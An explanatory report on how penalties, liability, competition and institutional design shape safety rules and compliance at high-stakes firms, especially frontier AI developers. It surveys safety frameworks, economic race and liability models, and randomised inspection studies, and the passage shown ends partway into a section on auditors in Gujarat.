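# How Incentives Shape Safety Rules and Compliance in High-Stakes Technology

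## What safety rules are and who has reason to follow them

Safety rules in high-stakes technology are standards for what an organisation must or must not do to prevent something dangerous it controls from killing people or wrecking property. Governments write some of these rules, but organisations write many more themselves. A chemical company decides how often its staff will inspect a valve, and an AI company decides which tests a model must pass before public release. Often the organisation that wrote a rule also judges whether it has followed it. Do such organisations tighten their rules and follow them when the consequences of failure become more serious? And how much does their behaviour depend on penalties, competition and the design of institutions, compared with the character of the people in charge?

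Bigger dangers sometimes make people more careful, but it matters who bears the cost. Suppose a plant owner can spend $1 million on a better valve, which would remove a 1-in-100 chance of an explosion that does $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so the valve is worth buying for society as a whole. But if the owner would have to pay for only $50 million of the damage, the valve saves the owner $500,000 on average, half its price. The other $450 million is a safety externality, the part of a failure's cost that falls on people other than the organisation that caused it. If the damage doubled to $1 billion and the owner still had to pay only $50 million, the owner would have no more reason to buy the valve than before.

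AI companies write rules for much larger losses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous models, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or economic damage that runs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. People outside the company would bear most of a loss that size.

### Setting a rule, obeying it and rewriting it

Arguments about whether a company "takes safety seriously" often mix up three choices: what rule to set, whether to follow it, and whether to change it later. A bus company sets a rule when it limits drivers to nine hours at the wheel rather than twelve. It complies if depot managers really send drivers home after nine hours. If half the drivers have flu one winter and the company raises the limit to eleven, it is rewriting the rule. Rewriting is a form of rule-setting, but it needs watching separately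 because the company now knows what it gives up by following the rule. After the change, the company has a perfect compliance record even though its drivers are more tired.

A good compliance record means little unless we know how demanding the rule is. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reports that California's SB 53, a 2025 law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety policies, was negotiated down from a bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophes. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the outlet that the companies the law covers "are basically already doing these things". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of American state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Near-perfect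 compliance with such laws would be unsurprising and would not show that anyone had become more careful.

A company can also act more cautiously than its rules require. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes how, in February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that nine months later the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Someone who followed only the rules or only the releases would have missed one of these changes.

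*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best count so far of how AI companies rewrite their safety commitments, comparing successive versions of their safety documents commitment by commitment. About three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure excludes 173 commitments that the companies added, and it gives trivial and vital promises equal weight. Loosening a commitment also does not always mean that a company does less in practice. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a written promise it will not follow.

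### Where incentives come from

An incentive structure is the set of rewards and penalties that an organisation or a person faces for a choice. Most of the sources are familiar from ordinary life:

- Customers stop eating at a restaurant that made them ill.
- Investors want a higher return from a builder whose last block of flats cracked.
- Courts give a shopkeeper a reason to mop up a spill, since a customer who slips can sue.
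- Regulators can close a dirty kitchen.
- Insurers raise the premium of a driver who has had two crashes.
- Reputation travels by gossip: a plumber floods one house and the whole street hears about it.
- Pay and promotion act on the person rather than the organisation. A site foreman whose bonus depends on finishing by Friday has a reason to skip Thursday's scaffold check, even if the company would lose by it.

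Any of these can also push towards carelessness. A customer who wants a parcel tomorrow gives the courier firm a reason to hurry its drivers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, includes examples of pressure in both directions. Families have brought wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides, which gives developers a reason for caution. The Pentagon, as a customer, pushed for looser rules when it demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic lost the contract by refusing.

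Recruits are a less obvious source of pressure on companies to adopt safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recalls asking new hires who had joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they had turned down. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral witness to his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry that competes hard for a small number of researchers.

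### What a safety framework contains

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, set out their main safety rules in a document that researchers call a safety framework. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Zhu counts twelve developers that had published one by September 2026.

The basic idea is that if a model becomes able to do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place. OpenAI's framework is fairly typical, and its rules on biological and chemical weapons illustrate this structure.

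A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This help is measured against the tools available in 2021, so a model can reach the threshold even if other recent AI models could help just as much. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole engineering process without a human once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

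Each threshold has required safeguards. At High, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and must have defences against misuse before outsiders get access.

Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the group. It also complains that outsiders can't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

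OpenAI commits not to release a model that has reached High until its safeguards are ready. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

Some other companies' frameworks lack one or more of these parts. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the twelve frameworks. All twelve had some safeguards for released models and some arrangement for accountability. Fewer had the parts that would cost a company most. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

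Even when companies set thresholds, they can define them differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording on cyberattacks. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect from it, so the same model could cross the first and not the second. Companies also often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

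A company can therefore avoid an expensive rule without breaking or rewriting it, by concluding that the rule does not apply yet. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as a reason for revising its policy in 2026. Under the old version, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

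Applying the rule also takes judgment when a company discloses a possible risk. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It tightened security and paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI's written rule requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Whether the company followed this rule depends on two judgments that OpenAI makes itself: whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, and whether the new controls count as the required safeguards.

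### Promises, industry rules and law

A unilateral commitment is a company's promise to do something regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic's policy includes some, such as a promise to maintain at least its current level of protection on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The policy now lists other measures only as recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund read it as meaning Anthropic will adopt these stronger measures only if other companies do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

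Self-regulation means that an industry writes rules for its own members and enforces them. The AI industry has written rules but done little to enforce them. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. In December 2025, METR found only twelve published frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not kept the agreement.

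SB 53 now requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish such a framework, so a company that breaks its own rules may also break the law. The company still chooses most of what goes into those rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar arrangements. Companies have kept their voluntary promises somewhat separate from their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a second document about its legal duties and says that its original framework also covers practices that go beyond them, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its policy as "voluntary".

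### Two explanations of what organisations do

The structural explanation is that people's conduct follows from their position. A different person in the same job, with the same rivals, owners and penalties, would end up doing much the same thing. Even a conscientious manager whose firm loses business every time she slows down will eventually speed up, or the firm will replace her with someone who does. On this view, the remedy is to change the penalties and the competition.

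AI companies often reason this way about themselves. In statements collected by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind states that its framework will protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI takes account of marginal risk, the risk a product adds compared with a stated baseline, such as rivals' products already on the market. Conduct is better evidence than these statements, which may reflect what companies believe or only what they find convenient to say. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. A structuralist would expect four companies with different leaders to move the same way, but three of them could also have copied the fourth. Williams and Freund point out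 that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

The individual explanation gives more weight to leaders, professional conscience and culture. Its proponents accept that money matters, but think incentives usually leave people room to choose differently. One engineer might refuse to approve a design that another would pass, and a chief executive might accept a delay that another would not. Over time, such choices form a culture in which junior staff either do or don't report bad news to their superiors. Amodei makes this argument about AI, writing that its risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it. He adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

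The Future of Life Institute's grades offer this side some support. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66 and xAI 0.65, though both are American companies selling similar products. But they also differ in owners, customers and legal form, so the gap does not isolate the effect of their leaders' character. The explanations can also overlap. In Amodei's story about recruits, a company first chooses a responsible practice, and then competition for staff pushes its rivals to copy it.

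To separate the effects of leaders' character from those of incentives, researchers would ideally swap the leaders of two companies and change nothing else, or change the penalties and keep the same people. They cannot do the first and can only occasionally do the second, so they rely on several kinds of evidence, which do not always agree. In an economic model, a researcher can isolate the effect of a bigger fine by assuming that every owner is equally selfish, but that assumption rules out testing whether character matters. An experiment can measure the effect of one cause in the real world, for instance by sending inspectors to randomly chosen factories. Experiments work best for small, frequent failures, since nobody can assign catastrophes at random. Accident reports show how events unfolded, including who knew about a fault and who overruled whom, but investigators usually arrive after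 a disaster and rarely visit companies that took the same shortcut without an accident. A report may also attribute an explosion to one manager's decision where an economist would attribute it to a bonus that any manager in that job would have pursued, and both could be right.

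## What economic models predict when failure becomes more costly

Economists who study safety usually start by assuming that firms care only about profit. Few of them think this is true of real firms, but the assumption lets them work out how much penalties would improve safety if firms had no moral motive to prevent harm.

### What one firm expects to pay

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker analysed lawbreaking as a choice under risk. A rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the probability of being punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. If a factory saves $1 million by skipping a test, and inspectors catch one such factory in ten, the fine has to exceed $10 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. Becker pointed out that a government can reach the same expected penalty with many inspectors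 and small fines or with few inspectors and large fines, and that the second option costs it less.

But fines don't work on a firm that cannot pay them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause. Economists call them judgment-proof because no court can make them pay in full.

Suppose a chemical company has $3 billion in assets and a plant with a 2 percent chance of an accident that would do $20 billion of harm. A $50 million precaution would cut that chance to 1 percent. On average, the precaution would save society $200 million (1 percent of $20 billion), but it would save the company only $30 million (1 percent of $3 billion), because the company can't lose more than its assets. The company therefore declines the precaution, and would still decline it if the harm doubled.

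Such a company becomes more careful as failure becomes more costly, but only up to a point. Suppose a different precaution has the same effect but costs only $20 million. If an accident did $1 billion of harm, the company would refuse the precaution because it would save only $10 million. It would buy the precaution once the harm passed $2 billion. After $3 billion, its reason to take care stops growing. Harm in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which OpenAI uses to define severe harm, would be well past that point for all but the very largest companies.

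Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that judgment-proof firms also take on too many dangerous projects. If the chemical company could earn $100 million from a second plant with a 1 percent chance of a $20 billion accident, it would build the plant because it would expect to pay only $30 million for accidents. The expected harm, however, is $200 million.

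Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan say in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that earlier writers had neglected the difference between escaping court and being unable to pay. If half of all polluters escape court, courts can restore the expected penalty by charging the other half double, but doubling the damages has no effect on a company that has already lost everything it owns.

The company's decision also depends on the liability rule. The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for an accident however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. The company would then buy the $50 million precaution, because doing so would remove an expected liability of 2 percent of $3 billion, or $60 million. A company with less than $2.5 billion would still decline, because its expected liability would be less than $50 million.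 A negligence rule also works only if a court can tell which precautions were reasonable, which is hard with a new technology when the companies hold most of the expertise.

Dari Mattiacci (2003) adds that the effect depends largely on how the precaution works. In most examples, including the one above, the precaution makes accidents rarer, but some precautions make accidents less harmful instead. If an evacuation plan halved the harm from $20 billion to $10 billion, the chemical company would still pay $3 billion, so under strict liability it would have no financial reason to draw up the plan, however little it cost.

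Judgment-proof parties have little reason to buy liability insurance. Shavell gives the example of someone who buys $100,000 of coverage when a court could take only $30,000 from him. Seven-tenths of his premium would pay for a liability he would never have borne. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance improves incentives when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If the chemical company had to insure for the full $20 billion and its insurer could see the new precaution, the premium should fall by about $200 million. If the insurer could not see it, the premium would be the same with or without the precaution, and the company would lose even its original $30 million incentive to take care. Both situations have occurred under real insurance and bonding rules.

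Shavell's 2005 model covers individuals, not firms, though he expects many of its conclusions to apply to firms too. Firms may even be the harder case, because they can make themselves judgment-proof by putting their dangerous work in a subsidiary that owns very little.

### Speed is easier to reward than safety

So far the chemical company has behaved like a single person, but a real company has to get its employees to do what it wants. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled employees with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. A bonus for a measurable task makes time spent on it more valuable to employees, so they spend more time on it and usually less on work that nobody measures.

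Suppose an engineer spends 35 hours a week finishing a product and 15 looking for dangerous faults. Her company offers her $10,000 if the product ships by June, so she shifts to 45 hours on finishing it and 5 on looking for faults. Her manager sees that the product is on time but not that she spends ten fewer hours a week looking for faults, because a fault she would have found may not appear for years. A second bonus for each fault she reports might not help, because she could spend her five hours on trivial ones.

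Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer can sometimes do best by paying a flat salary, even when it could easily measure and reward part of the job. This works only if people do some of the unmeasured work without a reward, which their model assumes. The model therefore allows for some professional conscience, but a strong enough bonus for speed can outweigh it.

When failure becomes more costly, the engineer's 15 hours become more valuable, so her company ought to weaken the June bonus. But a judgment-proof company, one without enough assets to pay the damages it owes, would bear little of the extra cost and so have little reason to change her pay.

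### Promises that become costly to keep

A company might try to prevent this by promising in advance to put safety first. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why sensible promises often fail. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. But if people build anyway, the government will want to protect them, and people who foresee this go ahead and build. Economists call it time inconsistency when a promise that was sensible to make is no longer in the maker's interest to keep.

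Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI company promises to stop development if one of its models becomes too dangerous. The promise attracts staff and customers worth $300 million. The company sees a 10 percent chance that it will have to stop, which would cost it $2 billion, so the promise costs $200 million on average and is worth making. A year later, a model becomes too dangerous. The company has already received the promise's benefits and must now either lose $2 billion or break its word. It will break its word unless that would cost more than $2 billion, even if the executives are the same people and made the promise sincerely.

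Higher stakes can make the problem worse, since the AI model that most needs to be stopped may also be the most capable and the most profitable to release. Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its commitment to pause is consistent with this pattern, but there are other possible explanations.

If staff and customers expect the company to break its promise, the promise won't attract them. The company may therefore want to bind itself to the promise, for instance by supporting a law that would punish it for breaking it.

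### Cutting corners to beat a rival

Stopping costs more when a rival can carry on. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a level of capability, which is a random number between zero and a maximum called μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
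3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so teams gain little by cutting corners.

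Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same level of safety, each has a 1-in-n chance of winning. A team that takes slightly fewer precautions improves its chance of winning, but it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With μ at 2 and enmity (e) at 1, two teams would take every precaution. Five teams would choose a safety level of 0.4, and the race would end in disaster 60 percent of the time.

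The table below shows the results of the paper's formulas for different numbers of teams and amounts of information, with enmity fixed at 1.

| μ (importance of skill) | Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
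| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. The exception is a race where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in such a race, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with fewer.

Knowledge about capability also makes the race more dangerous. When every team can see everyone's capability, the leader reduces its precautions until the runner-up has nothing to gain by taking more risk. If the two are nearly level, the leader takes almost no precautions. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

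These teams become more careful as failure becomes more costly. If a disaster gets worse and nothing else changes, losing to a rival seems less bad relative to the disaster, which lowers enmity. In the race among five teams who know nothing, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. Each team expects to suffer the disaster too, unlike the chemical company, which ignored the extra harm because other people would suffer it.

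The model probably overstates the danger of the race because it assumes that the team with the highest score gets the whole prize, however small its lead. A slight cut in precautions can therefore win a team the entire prize. In most markets, the runner-up also earns something.

### How fast would AI companies race?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a softer contest to model a race among three AI developers numerically. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and decides how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. The risk of catastrophe rises with the models' capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge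 builds up. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all three have at stake.

Two forces make the developers go faster than they would if they decided together. The first is competition for a commercial prize. A year's lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, but at the rival's expense, so the industry as a whole gains nothing. The second, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a developer's extra speed endangers everyone's stake, but the developer considers only the danger to its own.

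To compare these forces, Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the accumulated hazard before a developer would accept it. If one rule bound all three developers, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 percent, just enough to make up for getting their profits later. A developer in a race would require about 8.3 percent, 33 times as much. The later profits account for 0.25 percentage points of this, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

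The result is a large difference in speed:

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
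| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule is the one that would maximise the developers' joint profits. It excludes both losses to everyone else and customers' benefits from faster progress. By this measure, racing is bad for the developers themselves.

One developer can't reduce the chance of catastrophe much alone. If it cut its research to the 0.06 percent that the common rule would require, its two rivals would slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three developers to the rule. The restrained developer would also have a strong reason to speed up again.

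Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Because the accord leaves each company free to choose its speed, Gan predicts it will not slow the race. It could still reduce the danger if it led companies to do more safety research. But if all three developers raised their safety share from 5 to 25 percent, they would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. With the same safety share under a common rule, the chance would fall to 4 percent.

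These numbers are less precise than they look. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the strength of the contest to make the model produce that figure. At that speed, later profits and the hazard externality together explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 points. Gan attributes the rest to the contest because nothing else in the model could explain it. If real companies race partly because their leaders are overconfident or badly want to be first, this method would count that as part of the contest too, so it can't separate the effects of competition from those of the leaders' character.

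The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule also depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap if it is done first, but only 39 percent if it is done second, because the two forces multiply each other. The average is 65 percent.

Gan's sensitivity checks show which results are fragile:

- When Gan varied the inputs one at a time, removing the contest first closed between 69 and 96 percent of the gap.
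- If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when removed first and 44 percent on average, so the hazard externality becomes the larger force.
- If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed, a common rule stretches it to 84 months, and the contest's average share barely changes.
- If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest can make the developers choose the assumed 50 percent.

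Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of catastrophe of 5 to 10 percent, which is below that last limit. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff. But if the survey estimates held for such a takeoff, the contest would explain none of the assumed speed, because earlier profits and the hazard externality would be enough to push developers past it.

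The prediction that a common rule would be much slower than a race is more robust than the division of blame, because Gan calculates the common rule's pace without using the strength of the contest. It still depends on safety researchers learning quickly enough to make delay worthwhile. If they learned nothing, delay would only add months of exposure to a dangerous technology, and developers would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule.

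### When danger slows the race

In Gan's model, each developer chooses a fixed research share. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. While the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can race at full speed, pause, or pace itself by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

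Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

- When the danger is low, the firms race. Neither would stick to a slower pace, because it could earn more by racing whatever its rival did.
- When the danger is moderate, racing and pacing are both possible. Each firm will race if it expects the other to race, and pace itself if it expects the other to do the same.
- When the danger is high, the firms will not race forever. Even against a rival that never slows, a leader gains by easing off for a while.

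In one example of moderate danger, each firm's future profits, measured against current profits, are worth 0.40 if both pace themselves and 0.345 if both race. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, so it doesn't slow down alone. Two pairs of firms with identical incentives could therefore behave differently, depending on what each firm believes about its rival. The character of the people in charge could matter a great deal here, because a chief executive whose rivals trust her to keep her word might move both firms from racing to pacing.

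In these race models, more danger encourages restraint, with two qualifications. First, if the technology is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and cost too much. Second, the firms respond only to danger to their own profits. A disaster that bankrupts both firms and kills a thousand people gives them the same reason to slow down as an equally likely one that bankrupts them and kills a million. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace themselves more readily if they took losses to society into account.

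Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information on rivals' progress. If each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases a product, a firm could race in secret and build up a lead before its rival noticed. In the moderate case, the firms can sustain a slower pace only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms might gain from letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their unreleased models.

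The two results conflict because the races work differently. In the earlier model, each team chooses its precautions once, so knowing a rival's capability only helps it judge how many precautions it can drop. Here the firms keep watching each other, and the threat that rivals will respond by racing deters cheating. Real AI companies make many decisions over several years and can react to each other, so their situation seems closer to the second model. This is also relevant to Gan's prediction about the White House accord. If audits let companies see each other's progress earlier, they might help slow the race even without a limit on speed. But Gan points out that the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results.

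### Why firms race towards something they fear

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms still race.

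An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first firm to build AGI gains $20 billion if all goes well, but there is a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm $100 billion. The winner then loses $16 billion on average (70 percent of $20 billion minus 30 percent of $100 billion), while every other firm loses $30 billion on average. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather build it first. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, quotes Dziuda making the same point, that firms race "because other firms are racing" and a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

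This may explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. It also gives firms a selfish reason to want regulation, because a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses a related model to explain why the United States and China are both speeding up AI investment even though both acknowledge it could end in catastrophe.

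Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about what one firm can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, they find that if one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's main case, slight restraint has no effect on rivals, and drastic restraint has only a modest effect. The response depends on the size of the prize, with rivals slowing down when it is large compared with the rest of what a developer has at stake and speeding up when it is small. Both models also require the commitment to be credible, so the problem of time inconsistency applies here too.

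The models also differ on the effects of limiting resources such as computing power. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are only a few firms, it can also make the race safer, because the firms can do more safety work as well as move faster. In that case, limiting computing power could make the race less safe.

The finding that more competitors mean more danger doesn't hold in every model either. One of the three researchers, Polborn, reached a different conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, players compete through a risky activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more players reduces recklessness. Gan's result also weakens if each new developer adds its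 own hazard to the total. Developers may then race less hard as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

In Polborn's model, the players can value the prize differently, but they all end up choosing the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. Replacing a leader with a more careful one could therefore change everybody's behaviour, but only if the leader replaced was the most reckless.

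### When competition makes firms more careful

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) takes a much more favourable view of competition. In its economic model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several firms competing for customers. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training to make such mistakes rarer.

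Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. With five agencies selling fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale of similarity from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that an agency's profit responds about 2.3 times as strongly to its own accident costs as the industry's combined profit does. The combined profit responds less because part of the agency's gain is its rivals' loss. Business-stealing also drives Gan's race, but there firms do it by being faster instead of safer.

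Adding competitors doesn't always make each firm safer, because it also leaves each agency with fewer sales and so less to gain from fixing its chatbot. In the same example, going from two agencies to five would cut each agency's incentive to invest by about a third. The provider, by contrast, has more incentive to invest when it has more customers, because its safety work benefits all of them at once.

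Even so, the provider may invest too little. Together, its customers would be willing to pay for a safer model, but each bargains over its own fee, and the provider captures only part of the value it creates. Making the provider legally responsible for some of the agencies' existing accident costs would not help, because the provider would raise its fees. New penalties could help if extra training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, they mainly make the business less profitable and give the provider less reason to invest in it.

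In Tsoy's model, firms invest more in safety overall when a regulator raises the fines for accidents. This result differs from that of the race models mostly because of who bears the harm. A travel agency bears the harm from its own chatbot's mistakes, and its rivals benefit from them. In a race to AGI, one company's mistake ruins its rivals too, so no company gains customers by being more careful.

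Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes and considers only smaller errors that firms can reduce by collecting more data. These errors happen often enough for a firm to notice them and work out their cost. By contrast, a firm may never learn that it prevented a catastrophe, and it would not survive to pay for one it caused. Tsoy's agencies also earn nothing extra for arriving first, whereas most of the race models are about competing to be first.

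A single AI company can face both kinds of incentive. It sells a chatbot whose everyday mistakes drive customers away, and it develops new models whose worst failures would harm everyone. If both kinds of economic model are right, competition will push the company to fix mistakes its customers notice while it neglects precautions that protect everybody else. A good record on everyday mistakes would then be weak evidence that the company guards well against catastrophe.

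## Randomised experiments on inspections, auditors and fines

Economists who model penalties assume that firms respond to them. It is hard to tell whether real firms do by comparing factories that inspectors visited with factories they didn't, because inspectors go where they expect trouble, so the visited factories are usually more dangerous to begin with.

Comparing the same factory before and after an inspection can also mislead. In testimony to the US Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) points out that injury rates usually fall soon after a spike, whether or not anyone inspects. Suppose a sawmill that averages four injuries a year has ten in one unlucky year. If an inspector visits and the sawmill has four injuries the next year, the drop may look like an effect of the inspection even though the sawmill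 has only returned to its average.

Voluntary safety schemes are just as hard to judge. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, reports that members of its Voluntary Protection Programs have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages. But a firm needs a below-average injury rate to join and stay in the scheme, as Levine notes, so members would look safer even if the scheme did nothing.

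Random assignment avoids these problems. If a coin toss decides which factories get an inspector, the two groups will be alike on average in everything except the inspections, even in things nobody measured, such as how conscientious their managers are.

### Who pays the auditor

Many safety rules depend on third-party audits, in which a body that is neither the regulated organisation nor the government checks compliance. The organisation usually chooses and pays its auditor, and AI companies have agreed to hire theirs too. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, India.

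Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to both the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards were strong on paper, as an auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

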